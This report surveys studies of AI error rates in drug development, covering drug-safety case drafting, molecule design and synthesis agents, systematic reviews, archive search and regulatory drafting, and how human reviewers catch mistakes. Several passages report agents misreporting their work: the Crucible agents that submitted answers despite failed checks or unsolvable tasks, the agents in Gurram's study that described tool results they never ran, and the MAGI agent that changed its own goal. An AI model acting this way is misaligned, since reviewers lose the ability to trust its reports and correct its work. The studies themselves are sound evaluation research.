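A drug-safety specialist can still catch the error by opening the email, which shows that the nurse blamed hydralazine. They might also know that a lupus-like illness fits hydralazine much better than an antihistamine. If they read only the draft, they will see a complete and plausible account of a patient and a drug she really takes.

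In the trial that CIOMS describes, people checked every extraction. The model extracted an average of 69.4 facts per case, of which 2.4 needed manual correction. That count excludes any errors people missed.

A missed error can also affect later drafts. Another company in the CIOMS report uses AI to translate side-effect reports, and a human translator checks every translation. The system stores the translators' edits and regularly uses them to update the model. If a translator overlooks a wrong drug name, the model may learn from it as if it were correct.

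At the signature step, a named person takes responsibility for one version of the text. If the specialist who reviewed the case also signs it, the signature adds accountability but no new check. A second signer can catch the swapped drugs only by opening the email too. The signature should apply to a stored copy, and any later edit should require a new signature.

*Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* recommends giving access only to people qualified to review, approve or override AI output (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025). The review covers manufacturing, but this advice would suit drug safety too. The review also recommends logging each decision, override and piece of feedback.

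Such a log is part of the audit trail, the record of who or what did what to a document, and when. It cannot stop the wrong name from leaving the company, but if the nurse later complains that the company blamed the wrong drug, staff can use the audit trail to see that the model swapped the names and the specialist approved the draft without changes. They can then look for similar swaps in other cases drafted by the same version of the model. They need to know which version that was, and CIOMS advises companies to document each deployed version in detail, along with any outside components critical to its performance.

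European manufacturing rules may soon require more. *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* reports that a revision of Annex 11, which covers computer systems, strengthens controls on audit trails and electronic signatures. According to Qualitest, a software-testing company, the draft would require manufacturers to record everything users do on these systems, protect the record from changes and review it as part of daily work. Paris reported in April 2026 that the revision drew many comments during consultation.

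### How AstraZeneca's ChatInvent works

In molecular design, the AI is proposing something new, so there is often no source document to check its answer against. *Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes how AstraZeneca handles this in ChatInvent, its chat system for designing molecules and planning how to make them.

A chemist might ask ChatInvent for molecules similar to the cancer drug Gleevec that dissolve less readily in fat. The language model passes the work to established programs rather than designing the molecules itself. One program generates structures, another predicts their properties, and a third proposes ways to make them. An early version sometimes tried to solve chemistry problems directly, so the developers instructed it to use the programs for all chemistry.

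That early version was a single agent with instructions for every program. As the developers planned for more programs and longer tasks, they decided one agent would not be reliable enough. In the current system, a supervisor agent splits the chemist's request and passes the parts to specialized agents. One handles design, another handles synthesis, and a third handles jobs such as turning a compound's name into a structure. A separate agent analyzes data files. Each agent normally sees only its own part of the request because, in tests, agents given the whole request sometimes replied that they could not answer questions they were equipped to handle.

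The handovers introduced new errors. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text called a SMILES string, and the supervisor sometimes cut off the end of long strings when passing them on. The shortened string can still be valid but represent a different molecule. For example, removing the last letter of CCO, which is ethanol, leaves CC, which is ethane. Checking that the string is valid would not catch this, just as checking that hydroxyzine is a real drug would not catch the swap in the nurse's case. The developers fixed this by letting some agents see the chemist's original request. They fixed other errors with stricter instructions, sometimes in capital letters, and a newer language model removed some without further work.

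The team compared the two designs by asking each one 33 typical questions three times. The agents received stored results instead of running the real programs, so the test measured how well they organized the work. The multi-agent system was faster and processed less text. It made more errors when calling programs but often corrected them. It completed the full sequence of steps more often, but it also followed a wrong sequence slightly more often. He and colleagues count both complete and partial sequences as successes, and by that measure the multi-agent system succeeded slightly less often.

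The test did not cover whether the molecules were worth making or whether chemists noticed when something went wrong. It also did not include different wordings of the same request, although according to the paper, small changes in wording can have a drastic effect.

ChatInvent shows chemists on screen which programs its agents choose, what they enter and in what order. The results include pictures of the molecules, which chemists can open and edit in a drawing tool. They can also rate or comment on answers. Chemists decide what to ask for, which molecules to pursue and what to change in the next request. The system handles long conversations poorly when someone refines results step by step, so chemists may need to check that later answers still meet earlier conditions.

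The paper describes no formal signature, and GxP rules do not require one this early. He and colleagues do call for governance to ensure that people validate and document outputs. Each change of the underlying language model took at least a week of adjusting instructions and testing, so results from one version may not hold for the next.

### How OrchestRA moves the person further out

OrchestRA, a research system from the Institute of Science Tokyo, leaves more of the work to its agents. *Democratizing Drug Discovery with an Orchestrated, Knowledge-Driven Multi-Agent Team* (Suzuki, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2025) describes three specialist agents and a coordinator. The biologist agent searches a database of more than 13.9 million links between genes, drugs, diseases and other items to suggest a target. The chemist agent generates molecules and estimates how tightly they bind to the target.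 The pharmacologist agent simulates how the body would handle the molecules and predicts their toxicity.

If the pharmacologist agent rejects a molecule, the chemist agent uses its criticism to redesign the molecule. This repeats until the pharmacologist agent approves one or the system reaches a set number of rounds. A person can approve the target and steer the work with instructions such as "improve metabolic stability". Suzuki and colleagues call this human in the loop, which is accurate for the choice of target. During the redesign cycle, however, the person is closer to being on the loop, because the agents generate, reject and change molecules without waiting for approval.

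OrchestRA also has a hard check that stops the run if the chemist agent produces an invalid SMILES string, so the other agents don't work from it. The check does not test whether a valid molecule would make a good drug.

In a demonstration, the team asked OrchestRA for a diabetes drug. The biologist agent proposed HNF1B, a protein that switches genes on and off, and a person approved the target. The other agents then designed a compound for it. Their optimized compounds had better predicted bioavailability than compounds the team had modified at random, meaning that more of a dose should reach the bloodstream. All of this was done on computers, and Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory tests are still needed.

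A more basic problem is that the proposed compound might worsen the form of diabetes linked to HNF1B. Suzuki and colleagues explain that people with only one working copy of the HNF1B gene can develop diabetes because they have too little of the protein's activity. Yet they argue that their compound probably blocks HNF1B from attaching to DNA, which would reduce that activity further. The agents were selecting for tight binding and suitable behavior in the body, and neither criterion shows whether a drug should block its target or help it. The person who approved HNF1B did so before the compound existed, so somebody would need to ask this question again once the design was finished.

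In ChatInvent, a natural point to ask that question is after the chemist sees one set of molecules and before they request the next. OrchestRA logs the agents' full sequence of steps, so a reviewer could trace the decision afterwards. In either system, the chemist or reviewer has to know enough biology to notice the problem.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the source, open at the relevant passage, with enough surrounding text to understand it. A link to one highlighted word is not enough, as the swapped drugs show. A translation can be a poor substitute for the original. In the study by Hakim and colleagues, experts judged the AI's English by comparing it with an English reference that bilingual colleagues had first checked against the Japanese. Without such a reference, a reviewer who cannot read Japanese could confirm that a case history makes sense but not that it is true.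 In molecular design, the equivalent of the source is the exact structure entered into each program and the settings used.

The reviewer also needs a change history that shows what came from the original report, what the model wrote, what software corrected and what a colleague edited. If the nurse sends a second email and the model updates the case, the specialist can look at the changes first, but should still read the whole case, because a new date may make an unchanged sentence false.

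The time needed for checking is easy to underestimate. In the case-processing trial in the CIOMS report, AI saved an estimated 39% of processing time, or about 20 minutes per case, which implies that about 31 minutes remained. If the average of 69.4 facts applies to the same cases, staff had about 27 seconds per fact, including the time for all their other work on the case. A patient's sex takes a moment to check, but working out from three emails when symptoms began may take several minutes. If managers judge the tool mainly by minutes saved, they will be tempted to shorten the checks that catch errors.

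Reviewers also need time to learn the tool. Benaïche (2025) reported that a pharmacovigilance team needed only a two-hour training session to introduce MyGenAssist, a tool based on ChatGPT. That may be enough to learn how to use such a tool, but learning how it tends to go wrong probably takes longer, and staff may have to relearn this after each new version.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to reject the draft. CIOMS wants drug-safety staff to feel free to challenge AI output based on their experience, and Romero-Obon and colleagues include a mode in which people can change or refuse it. The software needs a reject option, and the company needs a plan for rejected drafts, because someone then has to write the nurse's case by hand before the reporting deadline. If that is always the specialist who rejected the draft, and they still have the same number of cases to finish that day, they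 have a strong reason to accept the next draft.

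## Error rates in molecule design, synthesis planning and multi-step discovery agents

A chemist checking an AI-designed molecule, or a plan for making one, has no source document to compare it with and has to rely on their own knowledge, other software or an experiment. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often AI gets this kind of work wrong. None of their error rates comes from new laboratory experiments, and some of the researchers tested systems that their own employers had built.

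### Synthesis steps that give the wrong product

Chemists usually plan a synthesis backwards, a method called retrosynthesis. They start with the molecule they want and work out which simpler molecules would react to form it. They repeat this for each of those molecules until they reach compounds they can buy. One step that fails in the laboratory can make the whole plan useless.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SureRoute*, compared ten AI models with their own system, SureRoute, on single backward steps. The researchers all work for XtalPi, an AI drug-discovery company where hundreds of chemists use the system. SureRoute pools suggestions from several models, and a rule-based checker called ChemHarness then looks for chemical problems and moves suspect steps down the list.

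The test used 350 molecules from industrial projects. Each system could propose up to five ways to make a molecule, and experienced XtalPi chemists inspected the one it ranked first. They judged a step unsound if it had either of these faults:

- Another part of the molecule could react instead of the intended part, and nothing in the plan prevents this.
- The reaction has no plausible mechanism, meaning no believable sequence of bond changes that would lead to the product.

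| System | First choice matched the known route | First choice was unsound |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0% | 18.9% |
| Seven specialized synthesis models | 30.3–33.1% | 14.3–19.7% |
| SureRoute | 74.3% | 4.6% |

A first choice that differs from the known route may still work, because chemists can often make a molecule in several ways. The last column is therefore the better measure of error. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better on it than LocalRetro, the weakest specialized model, so Zhou and colleagues are not quite right to say that the three general language models did worse than every specialized model.

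In one example, a synthesis step looks correct but fails. The target molecule has a carboxylic acid group next to an ether, which is an oxygen atom linking two carbon groups. The obvious plan is to form the ether last, by joining 5-bromosalicylic acid to 2-chlorobenzyl bromide. The atoms balance, and the reaction looks like one from a textbook. But it needs a base, which removes a proton from the acid group more readily than from the phenol group that should form the ether. The acid group therefore reacts first, giving an ester instead. The published route avoids this by making the ether earlier and freeing the acid group at the end.

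In one example, all seven specialized models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 ranked the same faulty plan first. Claude Opus 4.8 instead proposed oxidizing an aldehyde, which ChemHarness passed. In another example, all seven specialized models and Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a reaction that tends to replace the wrong one of the starting material's two chlorine atoms. A company that asks a second model to confirm the first one's plan may therefore miss a mistake that both models make.

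SureRoute's 4.6% needs more caution than the other figures. XtalPi built the system, chose the molecules and employed the chemists who judged the proposed steps, and the paper's main text does not mention blinding them to which system had proposed each step. SureRoute can also look up published reactions for the exact target and rank a match first, so part of its advantage comes from the lookup.

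In a further test, ChemHarness reordered the top ten suggestions from each model, and the share of unsound first choices fell to between 0% and 6.9%. These rates count only the errors that ChemHarness can detect. The highest rate was for Chemformer because, for some molecules, all ten of its suggested steps broke a rule, so reordering could not put a sound one first.

Nobody ran these reactions for the test, so the chemists' verdicts are predictions too. Some of the steps they rejected might work well enough, while others they accepted would fail. The figures also apply to single steps, and a real synthesis usually needs several.

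### Written reasons that do not match the molecule

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chemist might read it to decide whether to trust a proposed molecule. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether the chemical claims in the chains of thought of four open-source models were true.

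Their software searched the reasoning for claims about functional groups, for example that a molecule contains a carboxylic acid. It then looked for the group in the task's molecules, which could include the one in the question, the one in the answer and a reference answer. A claim counted as false only if the group was in none of them. To test the software, one researcher with chemistry expertise read 257 of the extracted claims without seeing its verdicts, and confirmed that 249 were in fact claims about functional groups. Nobody estimated how many claims the software had missed. It was also less suited to checking broad arguments about how a reaction works.

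In one task, the model Chem-R had to produce the molecule that matched a written description. It got 41% of 3,300 descriptions exactly right. In about 31% of those right answers, the reasoning contained at least one false claim, such as a mention of nitrogen atoms in a molecule that has none. The study's figures imply that Chem-R was right about 37% of the time when its reasoning contained a false claim and about 43% of the time when it did not. Checking the reasoning for such errors would therefore have done little to help a chemist judge whether the molecule was correct.

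The answers depend only slightly on the functional groups named in the reasoning. When Li and colleagues changed these groups to wrong ones for 669 right answers, only 34 of the answers became wrong, compared with 276 when they made this kind of change in the question instead. Chem-R's answers depended somewhat more on the SMILES fragments in its reasoning. Changing those made 11.4% of the affected answers wrong, compared with 5.7% for changes to the named groups.

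The researchers also followed one model through its training:

| Stage of training | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|
| Before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After training on chemistry examples with written reasoning | 22.1% |
| After training that rewarded right answers only | 22.6% |
| After training that rewarded right answers only if the reasoning had no false claims | 4.3% |

The last stage did not reduce performance on the tasks, but the retrained model wrote its complete answer inside the reasoning in 22% of cases, up from 14%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may be choosing a molecule early and then describing it. If so, the description would be true but would not be the reason for the choice.

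A chemist can easily catch a claim about a chemical group that is missing from the drawing, but it is harder to tell whether a true and sensible explanation had much to do with how the model arrived at the molecule. Li and colleagues did not test whether false claims mislead chemists, so that harm is plausible but unmeasured.

### How one error spreads

An agent can act on its own mistakes before anyone sees them. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026), an article in BioPharma Dive, opens with a chemistry agent and the question of whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary (liver or bile system) side effect. The agent made a small mistake and kept going. Mukherjee asks what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision. For example, if an agent wrongly recorded that a molecule had no such side effect, a later step might leave the molecule out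 of liver tests.

*Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar failure in more detail. An agent had to predict the product of a reaction, check its structure and calculate several of its properties. It predicted the wrong product, then repeated its property queries without correcting the mistake and based its final answer on the wrong molecule. In such a case, a calculator can work correctly and still return the properties of the wrong compound. The paper uses the example to argue for a different kind of agent, so it does not show how common the problem is.

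Copying errors spread in the same way. In an example from *RxnMiner* (2026), Claude Opus 5 extracted reactions from a figure with a table that listed one product in three entries. The model left a chlorine atom out of the product, so all three extracted entries were wrong. The structure was still a valid molecule, so software that checks only the notation would have passed it.

Early errors can spoil more work than later ones. *Mozi* (2026), a paper on a drug-discovery agent, gives the example of an agent that selects the wrong form of a protein, one that plays no part in the disease. Every later calculation for that target is then scientifically invalid, even if the software performs it well. The paper recommends dividing the work into stages and starting each one only after the previous stage's results pass a check.

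A simple formula shows why long chains are risky. Suppose each step has a probability *p* of going wrong, and an error in one step makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that one step is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* steps are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A 20-step process with a 2% error rate per step has about a 33% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰). To reduce that chance to 5%, the error rate per step would have to fall to about 0.26%. A five-step synthesis would have a 65% chance of containing an unsound step at Claude Opus 4.8's error rate in the SureRoute test, and a 21% chance at SureRoute's.

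Real steps are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. One cause can produce many errors, as when a model misreads a style of drawing that appears throughout a paper. Errors then cluster in fewer runs. With an average error rate of 2% per step, the chance of at least one error in a 20-step run could range from 2%, if all the steps failed together or not at all, to 40%, if no run contained more than one error.

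A wrong input also makes later errors more likely. An agent that reports a property correctly 98% of the time will probably report the wrong value once it has the wrong molecule. This does not affect the chance of a first error, but it makes that error more damaging. Other errors do no lasting harm, because the agent notices them or the result never depended on them. The agents in AstraZeneca's ChatInvent, for example, often corrected their own faulty program calls. The formula therefore gives the chance of at least one error, which can be much higher or lower than the chance of a wrong final answer.

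### What a single wrong value does

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, independent researcher Gurram (2026) measured this effect directly. Agents did each task twice with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools, once normally and once with a single value in the first tool call changed by software. The new value was wrong but valid, such as another patient's identifier or a date 180 days away. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in the normal runs to 74.5% in the altered ones. Among pairs where no tool call failed in the altered run, the increase was 44.7 percentage points.

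The tasks did not involve chemistry, and the models, such as GPT-4o-mini, are old. The models failed more than half the time even when no value was altered, partly because their instructions did not list the inputs that each tool expected. Current models would probably recover from a wrong value more often. Still, the paired design is strong because the altered value was the only planned difference between the runs.

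Gurram's main results came from software that checked every tool call and answer against the correct data. Gurram also had three language models judge the same pairs from a short description of each task, and their judgments showed an increase of only 2.5 points. A judge that does not know the correct temperature, for example, cannot tell it from a wrong one.

People had the same difficulty. Three annotators judged 100 runs using the same short descriptions and agreed closely with one another, but their majority verdict differed from the software's in 18 of the 85 runs that the software could check. Gurram compared these 18 with the correct data, which supported the software in 16 cases and was ambiguous in the other two. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool, which a reviewer could have discovered by opening the log.

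### Wrong numbers from a faulty computer

Sometimes the log looks normal even when the results are wrong. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, with faults that made them return wrong numbers without warning. Three of the four researchers work at INTOSYN AI Labs, which offers a public tool for detecting such faults.

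Their drug example concerned hERG, a channel that carries potassium out of heart cells. A drug that blocks it can disturb the heartbeat, so companies test for this early. A prediction model scored 2,009 compounds for their risk of blocking the channel. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol then used the scores to pick the 402 highest-scoring compounds for measurement. It also used them to decide, for each of the 2,009, whether to test it or let it advance untested.

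The team gave the agent 16 sets of scores from faulty processors. Six sets changed the list of 402 compounds, and seven changed the decisions about testing. Two compounds labeled as blockers advanced without a test. In the cases the researchers examined, the agent had correctly followed its instructions using the scores it was given, so a more capable agent would have made the same decisions.

The totals would not have revealed the faults, because the list contained 351 labeled blockers with or without them. Whenever one blocker dropped out, another took its place. In an earlier series of 16 faulty runs, software checked that the stored data were intact and that every score lay between 0 and 1 and found no problems, but a check of the arithmetic itself flagged all 16 runs.

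Yi and colleagues then tried to correct the agent's decisions after it had read the faulty scores, which had changed 39 decisions across repeated runs. Replacing the file with correct scores fixed none of them, perhaps because the agent kept working from what it had already derived. Returning the agent to its state before it read the file, then giving it recomputed scores, fixed all 39. A scientist who finds an early error in an agent's work should therefore restart the agent from a point before the error, because correcting the file may have no effect.

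The team deliberately used faulty processors, so the study does not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary drug research. It shows that good reasoning does not protect an agent from incorrect numbers.

### Agents that ignored their own checks

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, found that some agents went ahead despite a clear sign that something was wrong, whereas the agent in the hERG study had no such sign. The university researchers gave 14 language models 1,078 chemistry tasks and 75 software tools. The tasks ranged from designing molecules to interpreting laboratory data, and software graded the results against published answers or the conditions stated in the task. The best model, GLM-5.3, earned 54.5% of the available credit with the tools and 23.9% without them. The test did not include the leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which might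 do better.

In one task, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify a molecule from measurements. A tool reported that the agent's preferred candidate did not match the formula given in the task. The agent still ranked this candidate first, calling it the "most plausible real compound", and ranked a candidate with the right formula second.

Seven of the design tasks had no solution, and the correct response was to submit nothing. Across 14 models, the agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that one of the conditions "cannot be satisfied". Seven tasks are a small sample, but the result was consistent across models. It resembles the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe.

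DeepSeek-V4-Pro did something similar when calculating an energy difference. Four of its eight planned calculations exceeded the computing limit. The agent identified the remaining results as insufficient, but it filled the gap with an estimate and submitted a value twice the correct one.

Each of these errors was visible in the record of the run but not in the final answer. A chemist who received only the Qwen agent's first choice would have had to recalculate its formula to find the problem. A hard check like the one GSK used for drug names could have blocked any molecule with the wrong formula. Where no simple rule exists, the software could at least show the reviewer every failed check and what the agent did next.

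### What happened in real drug projects

Test tasks are tidier than drug projects, in which goals shift and data are patchy. *From Benchmark to Bench* (Llompart, Guner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conditions by replaying nine past projects from GSK, Sanofi and AstraZeneca with an agent called MAGI. The researchers built MAGI themselves and work at AstraZeneca and at AMD Silo AI, part of a company that makes AI chips.

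The team gave MAGI one starting compound and four related ones with their measurements, but withheld the other compounds that the companies later made. Over five rounds, the agent proposed new molecules, scored them with prediction models and chose about five to carry forward. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and either designed the molecules itself or used a separate molecule generator.

The agent met the goal in six of the nine projects, according to its own predictions. Neither way of generating molecules was consistently better. The outcome depended mainly on how accurate the prediction models were for the kind of compound involved. One GSK project aimed for a solubility outside the range of the model's training data, so the model was extrapolating. In a Sanofi project on renin, a protein involved in blood pressure, the model's predictions poorly matched the measurements of the withheld compounds.

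The six successes are also predictions. Nobody made the proposed molecules, and the models used to score the results had also guided the search. An agent searching for high scores may find compounds that those models overrate. In one of the successful GSK projects, the original chemists had measured how fast compounds crossed an artificial membrane. The model predicted how fast they would cross a layer of intestinal cells, a related property measured by a different test.

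The GSK project with the solubility problem also raises a question of control, because the agent switched on its own to predictions of another type of solubility. Its proposals then improved, but a project leader might have either approved the change as a sensible workaround or rejected it as moving the goal. MAGI stores a new version of the goals each time the agent revises them, so a person can at least find out about the change.

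The team also asked four chemists 28 questions in a blinded test. The chemists could not tell the agent's molecules from the companies' real compounds and preferred neither. They found the agent's reasoning plausible but incomplete. With so few people and questions, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. The agent's proposals may be as good as those of the companies' chemists, or experienced chemists may be unable to tell from a drawing which molecules are good. The withheld compounds came from real projects, in which many compounds disappoint, so resembling one of them is weak evidence that a molecule is good.

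Agents can also work earlier in a project, on the biology that suggests a target. Kosmos is an "AI scientist" from Edison Scientific, a company that sells access to it. It reads papers, writes and runs code to analyze a dataset, and produces a report with links to its evidence. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener and colleagues at the company asked independent scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports. The scientists found 79.4% of them accurate, but the rate varied with the type of statement:

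| Type of statement | Share judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis or interpretation of several findings | 57.9% |

These percentages are rough because they come from only three reports, with 102 statements split three ways. The pattern still makes sense, because a scientist can rerun an analysis or open a cited paper, but an interpretation may be wrong even when every fact behind it is right. Teams also act on interpretations when they choose a target. A reviewer who checked only the numbers and citations in such a report would leave the interpretations, its less reliable part, unchecked.

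### Which errors show on the page

The errors in these studies differ in what someone needs in order to find them:

| What a reviewer needs | Example of an error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The answer and a knowledge of chemistry | An acid group that will react before the intended group |
| The source or the log | A chlorine atom missing from a copied structure, or a failed check that the agent ignored |
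| An independent calculation | A wrong hERG score from a faulty processor |
| An experiment | A reaction with a yield far below the prediction |

Catching the first kind of error depends heavily on the reviewer's expertise. Nine of the ten models that Zhou and colleagues tested missed the faulty ether step. An experienced synthetic chemist could spot it in the drawing, but a biologist approving the same plan probably would not. Catching the second kind takes patience more than expertise, provided that the company has kept the source and the log and the reviewer has time to open them.

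Reading a model's answer is not enough to check a predicted yield, the share of the possible product that a reaction actually delivers. Crucible included 50 reactions with published yields. For one of them, GLM-5.3 raised the possibility that an additive might disable the palladium catalyst, dismissed it as "speculative" and predicted a yield of 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%. A careful chemist might also have suspected the additive, but could not have known from the text that the reaction would fail almost completely.

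The other models were no better at predicting failure. For reactions with measured yields below 20%, only one of the 14 models' 140 predictions came within 10 percentage points of the measured yield. Even the best model at this task was no more accurate than predicting the same yield for every reaction.

The same limit applies to many properties that determine whether a molecule can become a drug, such as how quickly the liver breaks it down, which was a problem with Insilico's early TNIK compounds. A model can predict such problems if it was trained on similar compounds. Its predictions are least reliable for new types of molecule, which are often the reason for using a generator.

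Every model also predicted a higher average yield than was measured. A chemist who asks for ten routes and picks the one with the highest predicted yield will therefore tend to pick one whose yield the model has overestimated. Running the doubtful step on a few milligrams before ordering materials for the whole synthesis would expose the bias cheaply, but reading the plan more closely will not remove it.

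## Error rates in literature review, regulatory writing and drug-safety reports

In document work, the right answer can usually be found in a written source, such as a trial publication, a study report or a nurse's email. Researchers can compare the AI's output with that source, and in a few studies they also measured how often people make mistakes on the same task.

### Finding and reading published studies

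A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, such as whether a class of drugs damages the liver, and combines their results. Much of the time goes to screening and data extraction. Screening means deciding which of thousands of search results belong in the review. Data extraction means copying doses, group sizes, results and other details from each study into a table.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares graduate-level researchers with otto-SR, a workflow that uses language models to screen studies and extract data. In a screening test of 32,357 search results from five reviews, otto-SR found 96.7% of the eligible studies and the researchers found 81.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the ineligible ones. At these rates, if a search returned 10,000 results and 100 were eligible, otto-SR would miss about three eligible studies and the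 researchers about 18. Each would also let through roughly 200 ineligible studies, which someone would have to read and discard. On 4,495 data points from seven reviews, otto-SR extracted 93.1% correctly and the researchers 79.7%.

Other models have done much worse at screening. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* reports a test of two models on the review's own search results. In a hand-labeled sample, Llama 3.3 found 67.5% of the eligible studies and Llama 4 Scout found 80%. The review team concluded that neither could safely exclude studies by itself. Yet *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reports that Llama 3.1, an older model from the same family, found between 90% and 100% of the eligible studies when screening titles and abstracts. The topic and the instructions may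 matter as much as the model. Chance also affects these scores. One of the five reviews in the Llama 3.1 test had only 20 eligible studies, so a single miss lowered the score by five percentage points.

These tests measured the AI alone. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested the co-pilot arrangement during six real systematic reviews. In one group, versions of the language model Claude extracted the data and a person verified them, while in the other, people did all the work. Judges who did not know which method had been used then assessed the results for 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

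| | AI with human verification | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items wrong or missing | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of available data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of reported data that was correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The AI-assisted method was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study, but about one item in eleven was still wrong after a person had checked it. The two methods' rates of major error were too close to distinguish, so nearly all the measured improvement was in less serious errors. Studies had an average of 148 items, and either method left about four major errors per study.

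Most of the errors were missing data. When either group entered a value, it was almost always right. Checking only the filled cells of the table would therefore have caught few of the errors.

This study used old versions of Claude, from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. The error rate after human review might fall by less, because it also depends on which mistakes the reviewer notices.

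### Asking questions of a company archive

Drug companies also keep decades of unpublished reports, many of them on drugs they abandoned. A scientist planning a dose for a new compound might want to know what happened with a similar one in 1995. *From Archives to Decisions* (Zheng, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoVerse, a group of agents built at Roche to search these records and write answers with links to the sources. The team tested it, running on GPT-4.1, with 15,762 files on 180 molecules. Some of the files were scans of old paper documents.

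The team asked seven questions about each molecule, and pharmaceutical scientists checked the answers against the original documents in a blinded evaluation. The table gives two error rates calculated from the published scores. The first covers all responses, including correct statements that the archive had no answer. The second covers only responses the scientists scored as positive, which in most cases means DiscoVerse gave an answer.

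| Question about the drug | Wrong, of all responses | Wrong, of positive responses |
|---|---|---|
| First dose given to a person | 9.1% | 12.9% |
| How people took it | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Highest dose in early trials | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Highest dose with severe adverse events | 7.6% | 15.1% |
| Effective dose | 11.4% | 28.6% |
| Treatment schedule | 5.7% | 9.2% |
| Margin of safety | 13.2% | 18.6% |

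The two rates differ most for the effective dose. For about 60% of the molecules, DiscoVerse correctly reported that no such dose was on record, which lowers the overall error rate. The 28.6% rate is more relevant to a scientist who receives an actual dose.

Zheng and colleagues instead emphasize recall, which was 100% for six questions and 98.6% for the seventh. Recall is normally the share of existing answers that a system finds, but here the scoring rules counted a wrong dose as a false positive even if the archive contained the right one. For the first human dose, the rules did not define a false negative. High recall therefore means only that DiscoVerse rarely failed to give an answer, right or wrong, when the archive contained one.

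Many errors came from mistaking animal data for human data, or planned studies for completed ones. Asked for the first human dose of one drug, DiscoVerse gave the amount researchers had fed to monkeys. For another drug, which nobody had yet taken, it reported that volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg without toxicity serious enough to limit the dose.

Zheng and colleagues describe the false positives as failures to understand context, not hallucinations, but their own list of examples labels one a "hallucinated adverse event". In practice, the distinction matters less than whether the reviewer opens the source. The answer with the monkey dose mentioned the animals, so a careful reader could spot the mistake without opening the source. The answer about volunteers contained no such clue, so its reader would have to check the source to learn that nobody had taken the drug.

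The study did not measure how often scientists would get these answers wrong if they searched the archive by hand. It also did not measure how many of DiscoVerse's errors they would catch in ordinary use, although Zheng and colleagues recommend the system for that kind of supervised work.

### Drafting an application to begin human trials

Before testing a new drug in people in the United States, a company files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. It includes written summaries of the laboratory and animal studies. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) used software called AutoIND to draft new versions of these summaries for two applications that the drug company Takeda had written by hand and the FDA had cleared. Most of the researchers worked for Takeda or for Weave, the company that sells AutoIND.

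AutoIND, running on GPT-4 Turbo, drafted the summaries for the first application in 3.7 hours from 18,870 pages of reports, and those for the second in 2.6 hours from 11,425 pages. Takeda's writers estimated that each job would take a person about 100 hours. The reported time saving of about 97% therefore compares a measured time with an estimate from experience, and it excludes the time needed to correct the first draft.

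One experienced regulatory writer scored the quality of the drafts from 0 to 3 on many criteria. The first application received 69.6% of the available score and the second 77.9%. A draft rated "acceptable" on every criterion would get 67%. These percentages are not error rates. Nobody scored Takeda's own summaries in the same way, so the study cannot show whether the AI's drafts were worse than a person's first draft.

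The scores for separate qualities are more useful than the totals. Correctness was above 89% in every section, but completeness in the toxicology summaries was only 32% for the first application and 59% for the second. Emphasis, which measures whether the draft highlights the important findings, was 6.7% and 37% in the same summaries. The drafts were three to five times as long as expert-written documents, but much of that length was laboratory methods and repetition. About 35% of the summaries lacked essential details of study design, such as the number of animals per group.

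AutoIND also produced some false statements. It gave the wrong onset time for an effect (the two values were 11 and 7 hours), wrote that a measurement had increased when it had decreased, and stated that larger doses had produced larger effects in studies where they had not.

Eser and colleagues say that they found no critical regulatory errors, but this is hard to reconcile with their own results. They had defined such an error in advance as a false statement or omission likely to change how a regulator interprets safety, effectiveness or compliance. Their definition gives two examples, and both kinds of problem occurred:

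- One example is a wrongly assigned "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose at which a study found no harm. Companies use this level from animal studies to help set the first human dose. AutoIND assigned such levels to experiments that involved no animals.
- The other example is leaving out the analysis of the dose formulation. Laboratories perform this analysis to confirm that the mixture they gave the animals contained the intended amount of drug. AutoIND omitted it every time that Good Laboratory Practice required it.

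The writers may have thought these cases too obvious or too easy to repair to mislead the FDA. That would be reasonable for a draft, but this reasoning should then appear in the definition. A company that read only the paper's summary would learn that there were no critical errors and might plan too little review.

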